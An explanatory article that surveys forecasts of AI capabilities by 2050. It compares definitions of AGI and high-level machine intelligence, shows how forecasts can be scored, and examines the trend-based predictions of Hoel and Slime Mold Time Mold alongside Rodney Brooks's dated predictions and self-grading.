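# Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2050

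## The 2050 forecasts and the terms they use

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) for 2050 range from somewhat better office software to machines that do all the world's research. In August 2021, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel wrote in *Futurists have their heads in the clouds* that he expected an "advanced version of things like Siri", Apple's voice assistant, which would keep people's calendars and help them write. *Science in 2050* (Adam, 2026), a feature for the journal *Nature*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as seeing "a good likelihood" that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) will be doing all scientific research by 2050, with perhaps a few people keeping up science as a hobby.

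Hoel's and Bostrom's forecasts may differ partly because Hoel wrote before ChatGPT appeared and Bostrom wrote after. But high expectations for mid-century predate ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 in which the median answer gave even odds of human-level machines around 2040 to 2050.

Most forecasts for the period fall into one of five groups. In *Predictions for 2050* (January 2022), Hoel and the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold extended the trends they saw and predicted better versions of existing tools. Sceptics of current methods hold that human-like AI needs discoveries nobody has made yet. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), for example, the AI researcher Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first.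 Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 projected when developers would have enough computing power to match estimates of the brain's. Its median was about 2050, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Other forecasters expect human-level systems within years, based on extending a curve from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The fifth group consists of surveys and forecasting panels, whose medians tend to fall near mid-century (2047 in a 2023 survey of AI researchers).

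### Classifiers, language models and benchmarks

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of named categories. Its builders give it many pictures labeled with the right names and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. For each new picture, it computes a score for every name on the list and answers with the highest-scoring one. A classifier with only "dragonfly" and "bus" on its list will label a teapot as one of them, unless its builders have added a way to decline. Its error rate is the share of test pictures it gets wrong. Slime Mold Time Mold expected that many classifiers in 2050 would still have trouble telling a dragonfly from a bus.

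A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples. The model generates text by predicting one word or piece of a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Companies turn language models into chatbots by training them further on how to answer people. People disagree about how far next-word prediction can lead. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that a model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict text well, which makes the range of things people can ask of it open-ended.

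Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In ARC-AGI-3, a recent benchmark, the system enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to work out the goal and then reach it. The test measures how many actions a system needs as well as whether it finishes, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. One model can get two very different scores on the same test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% when ARC Prize ran it with its standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

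### Strong AI, AGI and high-level machine intelligence

*Strong AI* means a system that can do about any intellectual task a person can. Slime Mold Time Mold used the term without defining it, and allowed that such a system might exist by 2050. The philosopher John Searle, who made the phrase famous in 1980, used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind and understand things. Forecasters care about what the machine can do, so strong AI in their sense could arrive without settling whether it has a mind.

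*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is now the more common name for the same idea, but the field has not agreed on a definition. Sarma and colleagues list eight in circulation. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues use a working definition that is a little easier to meet. It emphasizes measurable performance, requires systems only to equal people at most such work, and does not require systems to pursue goals on their own.

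*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a term from surveys. AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine-learning researchers, uses it for the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had asked about something easier, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One wording covers every task and the other most professions; one requires machines to be better and cheaper, the other only as good. Two surveys can therefore both report a date for HLMI and be about different machines. Sarma and colleagues use the term in both senses within a single review. (Language models drafted most of its prose, by the authors' own account, and people checked it.)

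Whether GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of that time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. GPT-5 easily meets that standard.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for ten abilities taken from a standard theory in the psychology of intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and only a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4 two years earlier. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory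 storage, which is the ability to learn new things from recent experience and keep them.

The number is open to doubt. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that a test long used on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. The total also depends on the choice of equal weights. The zero for memory is harder to dispute, and under a definition that requires the full range of abilities, it means GPT-5 is not AGI, whatever the weights.

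HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, is further off still, because it covers all the tasks human workers do, including physical ones such as fixing a leaking pipe. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, so a system could score 100% under their definition and still be unable to fix the pipe.

Public claims that AGI has arrived often don't define the term or name a test for it. After GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought AGI had been reached, though Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". As the AGI Society observes, neither man gave a definition or a test, so nobody else can check their claims. Astra scored close to the maximum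 on ARC Prize's benchmark in one of its two runs, but ARC Prize cautions against treating such a score as proof of AGI.

### What would make a forecast wrong

The simplest forecast gives a date. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still could not do this by the end of 1985, so the forecast was wrong. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page that collects such forecasts, also lists Elon Musk's May 2022 prediction, which put AGI at 2029. A date like this can be a deadline or a best guess, and forecasters seldom say which. AGI in 2027 would meet a 2029 deadline, but it would miss a best guess of 2029 by two years, as would AGI in 2031.

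Some forecasters give only a "no earlier than" date for a development. Such a forecast is wrong only if the development arrives before that date, so it holds even if the development never arrives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has used this form in a long list of predictions that run to 1 January 2050. He set out to grade them every year, beginning with *predictions scorecard* (Brooks, 2019).

If AI has already done something by 2026, that confirms any forecast that it would happen by 2050 and refutes any forecast that it would happen no earlier than 2050. If AI hasn't done it yet, neither forecast can be judged. People who review old predictions this early can therefore find failures only among the cautious ones, and this alone doesn't show that the bold forecasters were better at their job.

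Many careful forecasters give the probability that something will happen by a certain date. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI, put the chance of "transformative" AI (roughly, AI able to automate scientific and technological progress) at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A single outcome cannot refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but it can count more or less heavily against the forecaster. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower scores are better. A forecast of exactly 10% by 2036 would score 0.81 if transformative AI arrived by then and 0.01 if it did not. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

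The average score over many forecasts separates good forecasters from bad ones. One can also check calibration, meaning whether the events to which a person gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But the arrival of strong AI is a single event, and Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record of forecasting it. They add that good calibration on short-term questions, which the forecasting site Metaculus can show, does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

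A conditional forecast is wrong only if its condition holds and its prediction fails. The 2022 AI Impacts survey, for example, asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. If a war stopped most research for ten years and HLMI arrived later than they predicted, their forecasts would not be wrong, because the condition would not have held.

It is easy to overlook a forecast's conditions. Slime Mold Time Mold allowed that strong AI might come anyway, then presented their line about classifiers as an extrapolation of current trends. Strictly, they claim that classifiers will still blunder if the trends of 2022 continue, so a break in those trends would leave the claim untested. This reading is generous, though, and a forecaster who relies on it has told us rather little about 2050.

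### Whether a system can do it, how often, and who uses it

Forecasts also conflate three questions that can have different answers for decades. Capability is whether any system can do the task at all, even once and under good conditions. Reliability is how often a system succeeds across the cases it will be given. Use is whether people and firms have made the system part of their ordinary work.

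METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", shows the gap between capability and reliability. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In December 2025, METR estimated it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model therefore failed at about half the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. Failures add up when steps depend on one another. If a system gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time and cannot fix mistakes, it completes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the job about 90% of the time.

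People argue past each other when they mix up these terms. In November 2026 Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, on almost any road in almost any weather. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reply to him that driverless cars already carry paying customers. LeCun and his critic can both be right, because those cars show that a machine can drive, but only on streets their operators have chosen.

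Use can lag far behind both. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electric power. They apply the comparison cautiously because software spreads faster than motors, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But the distinction lets them reconcile forecasts that look opposed. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

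Bostrom's forecast that AI will do all scientific research by 2050 is demanding, partly because AI must be able to do the work dependably and the world's laboratories must also have handed it over by then. Even if he is right about what AI can do, the forecast could fail because universities are slow to adopt AI.

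## The view that AI in 2050 will be a better version of existing tools

In August 2021 Hoel complained that futurists write science fiction without the plot. One of his examples was the physicist Michio Kaku's sketch of a morning in 2100, in which you wrap wires around your head and order breakfast from a robotic cook by thinking. Since 2050 was 29 years away, Hoel asked how a person in 1992 could have forecast the world of 2021. Mobile phones, personal computers and the internet already existed in rough early forms, and American college costs had begun to climb. Hoel argued that the forecaster only had to choose which of these early trends to extend, without imagining new technologies. He proposed forecasting 2050 the same way, assuming that human nature stays much the same.

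Hoel knew which trends of 1992 had lasted, but a forecaster in 1992 would not have. American crime had risen for most of the previous thirty years, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected a very violent 2021.

On 1 January 2022 Slime Mold Time Mold tried the method themselves and got other bloggers to join in. They added their own rule, regression to the mean, by which they expected a return to older patterns where the twentieth century was historically odd and the oddity already seemed to be fading. They used it to predict more epidemics, more large households and less wage labour by 2050. The rule does not apply to AI, which has no older pattern to return to, so their AI forecast rests on extrapolation alone.

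That forecast takes up one short paragraph, and it is more careful than its most memorable line suggests. They agreed with Hoel that AI would matter in daily life, but only in obvious ways. People would still have Siri and Amazon's Alexa, but not Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. They wrote that we "might" have better image classifiers and "even decent chatbots", and that strong AI "may be a possibility by 2050", a subject they put off to another time. They then wrote, expressly as what the extrapolation method yields, that many classifiers would still struggle to tell a dragonfly from a bus. GPT-29, their joking name for a distant descendant of OpenAI's GPT-3, would turn out film scripts as formulaic as the average Hollywood writer's. They thought it might well take that writer's job but would not replace writing that needs "themes" or "meaning".

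This forecast does not claim that strong AI is impossible. Parts of it were bold for January 2022, when few people expected a language model to put professional screenwriters out of work. But it was far too cautious in saying that there "might" be decent chatbots by 2050, since ChatGPT came out eleven months later.

Some of the bloggers in Hoel's round-up of his favourite contributions to the project had similar expectations. Stephen Malina imagined AI everywhere and robots working in factories, with people still doing more than 95% of the hedge clipping because robots could not manage messy jobs. Sasha Chapin, at least half joking, predicted that his children would book a family trip to Marrakech through an AI that handled everything, and that he would blame the AI when the hotel staff were rude. He thought this would be more or less AI's largest effect on society. Malina's forecast is better,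 if only because it includes a specific task and a number, so people can check it.

### The last few percent

In a comment on the Slime Mold Time Mold post, Colin McGlynn said he found all the predictions plausible except the ones about AI. He thought the improvement predicted for 2050 was smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released little more than a year apart, and asked why progress would slow down so much.

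Slime Mold Time Mold answered that since AI research began, getting to 90% performance has often been relatively easy, getting to 95% much harder, and getting to 100% sometimes impossible. They acknowledged that this depends on the domain, and that machines had become far better than people at chess.

This argument is a couple of sentences in a comment thread, and the commenters said they were not going into detail. But many engineers would recognise the pattern, and some arithmetic shows how much the argument can support. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the errors. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of its pictures wrong in 2022 and its error rate halves every *h* years. After *t* years the error rate is 10% × 2^(−*t*/*h*), and 2050 is at *t* = 28. The figures below are illustrative. A "floor" is a share of errors that progress cannot remove, perhaps because the pictures are too blurred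 for anyone to identify.

| Assumption | Error rate in 2050 | Mistakes in 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors halve every 3 years | 0.016% | 16 |
| Errors halve every 10 years | 1.4% | 1,436 |
| Every 3 years, above a floor of 1% | 1.01% | 1,014 |
| Every 10 years, above a floor of 1% | 2.3% | 2,292 |
| First halving takes 3 years, each later one twice as long as the last | 1.0% | 1,021 |

Without a floor, changing the halving time from three years to ten multiplies the mistakes by about 90. With a floor of 1%, the same change only slightly more than doubles them, because the faster-improving classifier reaches the floor early and then stops improving. The bottom row is closest to what Slime Mold Time Mold described, since each gain is harder to get than the one before. In that row, the first three halvings take 21 years, and the fourth would not be complete until 2067.

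Even so, the classifier in the bottom row is right 99% of the time, which doesn't fit well with a 2050 in which many classifiers struggle to tell an insect from a vehicle. Most of the remaining mistakes would probably be on hard pictures, such as two similar species of dragonfly or a bus in fog. Real classifiers do sometimes make gross mistakes, especially on pictures unlike those they were trained on, but that is a separate problem from the slow improvement towards 100% accuracy. The argument in the comments would support the dragonfly line only if progress nearly stopped, or if "many classifiers" meant the cheap and neglected ones. In the second case, the forecast is probably correct but not very informative.

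Recent measurements of language models are closer to the fast end of the table. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. Output counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it unedited. The average failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace holds, the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper-bound scenario because progress in computing power and algorithms may slow.

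A defender of Slime Mold Time Mold could fairly reply that progress has been slow even in the stretch that was supposed to be easy. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from roughly 60% success in mid-2024 to just over 70% in late 2025. The data also cover only about fifteen months, less time than the failure rate takes to halve at the measured pace, so they cannot show whether the halvings get slower after success reaches 90%.

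Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, has a milder version of the argument, which he calls the "march of nines". As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises it, each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of engineering effort. Each nine cuts errors tenfold, which is about 3.3 halvings. On this account, a team that puts in the same effort each year will keep halving its errors at a steady rate without hitting a wall, and a team that puts in more each year will speed up. But long jobs need many nines, because failures add up over the steps. A system that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a hundred-step job only 36.6% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable finishes it 0.6% of the time. The last few percent may therefore matter much more for a system that runs a company's accounts than for one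 that sorts photographs.

The best current evidence on the sceptical side comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing code or updating a database. Part of its reliability score measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. Other parts measure how well the agent performs when instructions are reworded or a tool breaks, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose clearly but overall reliability rose only a little.

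This supports the general suspicion that machines become impressive before they become dependable. It is weaker support for the specific claim about 95% and 100%, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. An agent that fails the same third of its tasks every time is perfectly consistent by their formula. They found that newer agents can do more but are still erratic, which is compatible with an error rate that keeps falling.

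The percentage argument also covers only part of the 2050 forecast, because it applies only to tasks with right answers and a top score. Classifying pictures is such a task, but nobody knows what a 95% screenplay would be. The prediction about themes and meaning therefore needs another reason, and Slime Mold Time Mold gave none. Their chess example points to a further gap, since a chess program can beat everybody without playing perfectly if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. They also seem to have believed in the pattern for some machines and not for others. In the same post, they expected thirty more years of research to remove all the last problems with self-driving cars, where the last few percent are notoriously hard to fix.

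### Same method, different machines

The improved Siri is the most modest prediction in Hoel's AI forecast. He also expected AIs that would converse at a high level and have "human-like cognitive ability". Training and running one would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few large companies would own them and everyone else would send them questions. Lawyers and programmers, but not plumbers, would lose work to them. Artists would suffer most, because machine-made writing, pictures and music would saturate their markets. By 2050, he thought, machines would generate much of what people read, and AI would have become a serious political issue.

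Hoel and Slime Mold Time Mold used the same method less than five months apart, with the same AI systems to look at, but reached very different forecasts. Hoel forecast human-like conversation and the automation of office work. He focused on large language models and mentioned their scaling laws, the regular way in which such models improve as developers train them with more data and computing power. Slime Mold Time Mold forecast error-prone classifiers and perhaps a decent chatbot. They were thinking of image classifiers and of AI's long history of getting most of the way to a goal. The forecasts differed because the forecasters chose different trends to extend, and the method has no rule for making that choice.

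In the robotics part of their post, Slime Mold Time Mold started from the steepest price trend they could find, then assumed a smaller drop for robots. A gigabyte of computer storage cost about $10,000 in the early 1990s and a few cents by 2022. They calculated that the same fall in price would bring Spot, a four-legged robot that then cost $74,500, to under a dollar. They didn't expect anything so drastic, but they did think similar forces could turn robots like Spot into household goods. They never tried an equivalent calculation for AI, although they could have started from McGlynn's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3.

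### The skills that AI does not have yet

The main objection to this kind of forecast is that it covers improvements to AI's existing abilities but leaves out new ones. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, argues that forecasters have made this mistake repeatedly. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. Neural networks then learned to do many tasks without such rules. Later that decade, when most successful systems were classifiers or similar systems, a popular book described AI as "prediction machines". Language models that write and program made that description outdated too. Erdil also reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't include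 answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics.

Economic forecasts can rest on the same assumption without stating it. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, the estimate starts with the tasks that language models could take over, which make up about 20% of all tasks when weighted by wages. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would save about 15% of costs on them. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for "LLMs, but better", but objects that it keeps the 20% fixed for a decade while AI learns to do other tasks.

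Hoel's method could account for this by treating the arrival of new skills as a trend. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) does so. In 2021 AI could not reliably do arithmetic and wrote at most short snippets of code. By August 2026, according to the blog, it was answering century-old mathematical conjectures every week, though a footnote adds that nearly all of these answers were counterexamples. Anyone who extends this trend should expect AI to become good at things it is now bad at. Forecasting only better classifiers means predicting that the trend will suddenly end, which is a strong claim that needs its own argument.

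Erdil supplies part of a reasonable reply by granting that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. AI could already tell a dragonfly from a bus in 2022, so the objection about new skills doesn't apply to that prediction, though the arithmetic may still be a problem for it. The objection does apply to the prediction about scripts with themes and meaning, and most of all to everything that Slime Mold Time Mold's paragraph leaves out.

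Past surprises don't show what the next one will be. Philosophical Multicore says it is hard to predict which skills AI will gain, or in what order. The same post adds that robot electricians better than the best human ones would not be surprising by 2029, while Hoel expected plumbers to still be safe from automation in 2050. Neither offers a measured trend for robots in the building trades, and the claim that "AI will learn new things" is compatible with both forecasts. Forecasters who consider only existing skills will miss some developments, but they can at least give numerical estimates for the others.

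Patel (2025) writes in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies deliberately "bake in" many of their models' new skills. A supply chain of firms builds practice environments that teach a model to do things like navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If most skills come this way, models will gain the skills that somebody pays to develop, and the result will look more like a large collection of tools than a machine that can learn any job. Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job as people do, which would make the baking pointless, or they won't, in which case he doubts the short timelines to AGI.

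This reply is more convincing for 2028 than for 2050. It is sensible to bet that over the next few years AI will mostly do what it does now, only better, and Erdil's warning is about forecasts that look further ahead. Over 24 years, companies that add skills to AI one at a time could automate a large share of office work without anyone building strong AI. People might still call the result a set of tools, but it would be much closer to Hoel's forecast for 2050 than to Slime Mold Time Mold's.

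### Why "Predictions for 1950" is no test

A month after their forecast, the bloggers at Slime Mold Time Mold published a companion piece, *Predictions for 1950* (2022), that seems to show the method working. It is written as a newspaper column from 1922 that extends the trends of its day by 28 years, and nearly all of its predictions came true. The columnist foresees electric wiring in nearly every house, a refrigerator in the kitchen and a radio in every home. Live-in servants will all but vanish. There will be another war with Germany, worse than the last, and a slump so bad that people will call it the Great Depression.

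Slime Mold Time Mold wrote the list in 2022, and in the comments they describe it as what someone using the technique in 1922 "might have (correctly) come up with". Hindsight spoils it as evidence, because they could pick the trends that had lasted and drop the ones that had died. A real forecaster has to make that choice without knowing the outcome. One commenter, Basil Marte, named a trend they had dropped. Naval rivalry in the early 1920s pointed to an American war against Britain and its ally Japan in about 1930, and a columnist of the time might well have predicted it. The column also leaves out electronic computers, which existed by 1950 and for which 1922 had no obvious trend to extend. Slime Mold Time Mold wrote the column for fun, though, and didn't offer it as proof.

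A fair test needs a forecast from someone who did not know the outcome. In 1900, a writer named Mason described the American home of 1950. The Saturday Evening Post's *How the 1950 Home Looked in 1900* (2012) counts more than 60% of his predictions as correct, including the replacement of horses by cars. That is a respectable score over fifty years, although it is the magazine's own assessment and predictions about houses may not tell us much about AI. Mason wrongly predicted that liquid air would cool homes instead of refrigeration and that most Americans would still rely on servants. The 1922 column is right about the servants, but Slime Mold Time Mold wrote it with hindsight.

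## The view that human-like AI needs discoveries that have not been made

Anyone who forecasts by extending a trend assumes that it leads to the predicted result. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI researchers of assuming this without good reason, and he called the mistake the first-step fallacy. Someone who calls a success a "first step" takes for granted that the remaining steps exist. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, compares this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing.

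In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people declared that it was all over for humans. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and the systems that later learned to translate and to recognise pictures use almost none of its methods.

The fallacy shows that early success is weak evidence that an approach will lead to human-like AI. But neither the fallacy nor a list of failed predictions shows that an approach is wrong. Dreyfus recognised this in a letter to The New York Review of Books in the 1970s, where he criticised the argument that AI would go on disappointing people because it always had. He wrote that his own book gave reasons why programs had failed at the points where they did.

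Bar-Hillel doubted machine translation for a reason of this kind. He argued in 1960 that no program, existing or imaginable, could work out that "pen" means a child's playpen in "The box was in the pen", because this takes knowledge of how big boxes and pens are. He was right about the programs of his day. It took roughly sixty years, but researchers found methods by which machines pick up such knowledge from text, and current language models translate the sentence without trouble. Sceptics today could likewise be right that AI lacks something essential but wrong that nobody will find it by 2050.

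### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has put dates on his doubts. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, using three labels. Besides "no earlier than" a year, he uses "by" a year, meaning that the thing will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 1 January 2050, when he will have just turned 95. A few predictions have both an earliest and a latest date. These entries matter most for the question of human-like AI:

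| Prediction | Date given in 2018 |
|---|---|
| The field agrees on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into repeated patterns | In the lab no earlier than 2023, deployed in 2025 |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
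| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people as a six-year-old understands them | Not in my lifetime |

The mouse entry is the hardest to interpret. Brooks wrote that for every AI system of 2018 one day was a repeat of another, and that he would need a separate post to explain what he meant. That note was still beside the entry in January 2026. He presumably means an animal's continuous life, in which today's experience changes what it does tomorrow. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which points to the same gap. But "the level of a mouse" is not a test, so people will argue about whether any system presented before 2030 counts.

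The dog entry has a similar problem. A reader told Brooks in 2018 that the word "seems" would let engineers take shortcuts, and guessed that robots could give people a pet-like experience within five years. As for the six-year-old, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on stories that test whether they can follow another person's false beliefs. Brooks would not accept this as understanding. Brooks (2025) argues that we can fairly guess what else a person can do from seeing them do one task well, but that the same habit misleads us about machines.

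He based these late dates on how much engineers had already built. In 2018 he considered electric cars relatively easy because carmakers already knew how to make nearly every part at scale. He thought a technology that existed only as a prototype was a long way off, and one that nobody had even shown in a laboratory was a very long way off. He put human-level intelligence in the last group. Researchers were less than 1% of the way there, he wrote, and had no real ideas about how to get to 5%. He admitted that he had made up the percentages, and apologised in case they were ten times too high. The most important step in his argument is therefore a hunch, though he had worked in the field for forty-two years.

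He has since described one possible discovery, a replacement for today's neural networks. The artificial "neurons" in these networks multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add up the results and pass the sum through a simple function. Researchers settled on this design by 1960, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) calls it extraordinarily primitive compared with what neuroscientists have learned since. Because training these networks now costs billions of dollars, he expects many attempts to replace them, with several candidates but no clear winner by 2036.

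### Four speeds, and the self-driving taxi

Brooks thinks most bad forecasts come from confusing processes that run at different speeds. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks), a post of August 2026, gives rough figures for each. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build in months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly every AI advertisement on them was about agents. Large-scale deployment usually takes twenty years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of continuous use at scale. A breakthrough often sets off a gold rush, with improvements every six months, and people who see it expect deployment and the economy to move just as fast.

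His main example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he saw a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. A 2007 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, made the idea look practical, and in 2012 he rode in a Google car that was a forerunner of Waymo's taxis. By August 2026 Waymo, the leading American service, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

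Those taxis have nobody at the wheel, but people still help them. According to Brooks, a car that cannot work out what to do contacts a remote operator, who sends advice, such as to go around a parked truck, but does not steer. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs like shutting a door that a passenger left open. Stationary Waymos blocked junctions across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some had stopped to request confirmation from a person, and the requests had piled up. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help in normal traffic, though Brooks gives the common belief as "every few miles".

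This history is a good reason not to infer a date for general use from a demonstration, but it is weaker evidence about when human-like AI could first exist. If somebody had the missing idea in 2026, Brooks's own pace of ten to twenty years from idea to solid laboratory demonstration would put the demonstration between 2036 and 2046. A robot with a six-year-old's understanding would still be out of reach in 2050 only if the idea came later, or if several ideas were missing and each had to wait for the one before. Reliability would take longer. Brooks's rule is that robots need at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further nine, so a robot first shown in 2040 would reach 99.9% in 2050 at the earliest.

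The length of the research stage also depends on when one considers it to have begun. Brooks says that language models took sixty years to develop, since their basic parts date from around 1960. But the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design they use, appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. By 2050, it may turn out that the missing idea had already been published by 2026.

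When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that every generation mistakenly thinks "this time is different". He may well be right about deployment, where he has many examples. Applied to discoveries, though, his answer is close to the argument Dreyfus rejected, that AI progress will be slow because it always has been.

### How Brooks grades himself

Few forecasters have made their predictions as easy to check as Brooks has. In the January 2026 scorecard, he concludes that his predictions have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic, though some of his grades are generous.

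Brooks counts large language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, although in the same scorecard he describes them as built on top of deep networks with many more layers. In the comments on the original post, a reader whom he addressed as Yann objected that deep learning was not going to go away. Brooks replied that he had never meant that it would. He expected the hype about it to burst and a new "poster child" to take its place, one that applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. On that reading he can fairly claim to have been right, though the hype moved to language models without bursting first. But the prediction was then about fashion, so its success does not support the view that progress needs something other than deep learning.

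Rodney Brooks had predicted when the next big thing in AI would arrive, but he did not recognise it when it came. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he thought that large language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). A year later he declared them the next big thing. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

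His choice of labels also protects him, because most of the predictions on his list are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, and a late arrival cannot prove them wrong. Five of the fourteen predictions in the AI table have a "by" date. Four of those are about what researchers, the press or the field at large would say, such as newspapers reporting that the era of deep learning was over. The fifth is that there will be dexterous robot hands by 2040, and he wrote "I hope!" beside it.

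He predicted widespread use of the conversational agent by 2025, and he marks this as a miss. He says that ChatGPT stopped falling into recognisable patterns but has no lasting memory beyond the text it is processing. This is a strict judgement against his own forecast, since chatbots can now save notes about their users and consult them later. The miss still supports his scepticism, because it means that AI was harder than even he had thought. He often makes this point about predictions that succeeded, too. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he says both that he was far too optimistic about robots that help old people in and out of bed and that his date of no earlier than 2028 was right.

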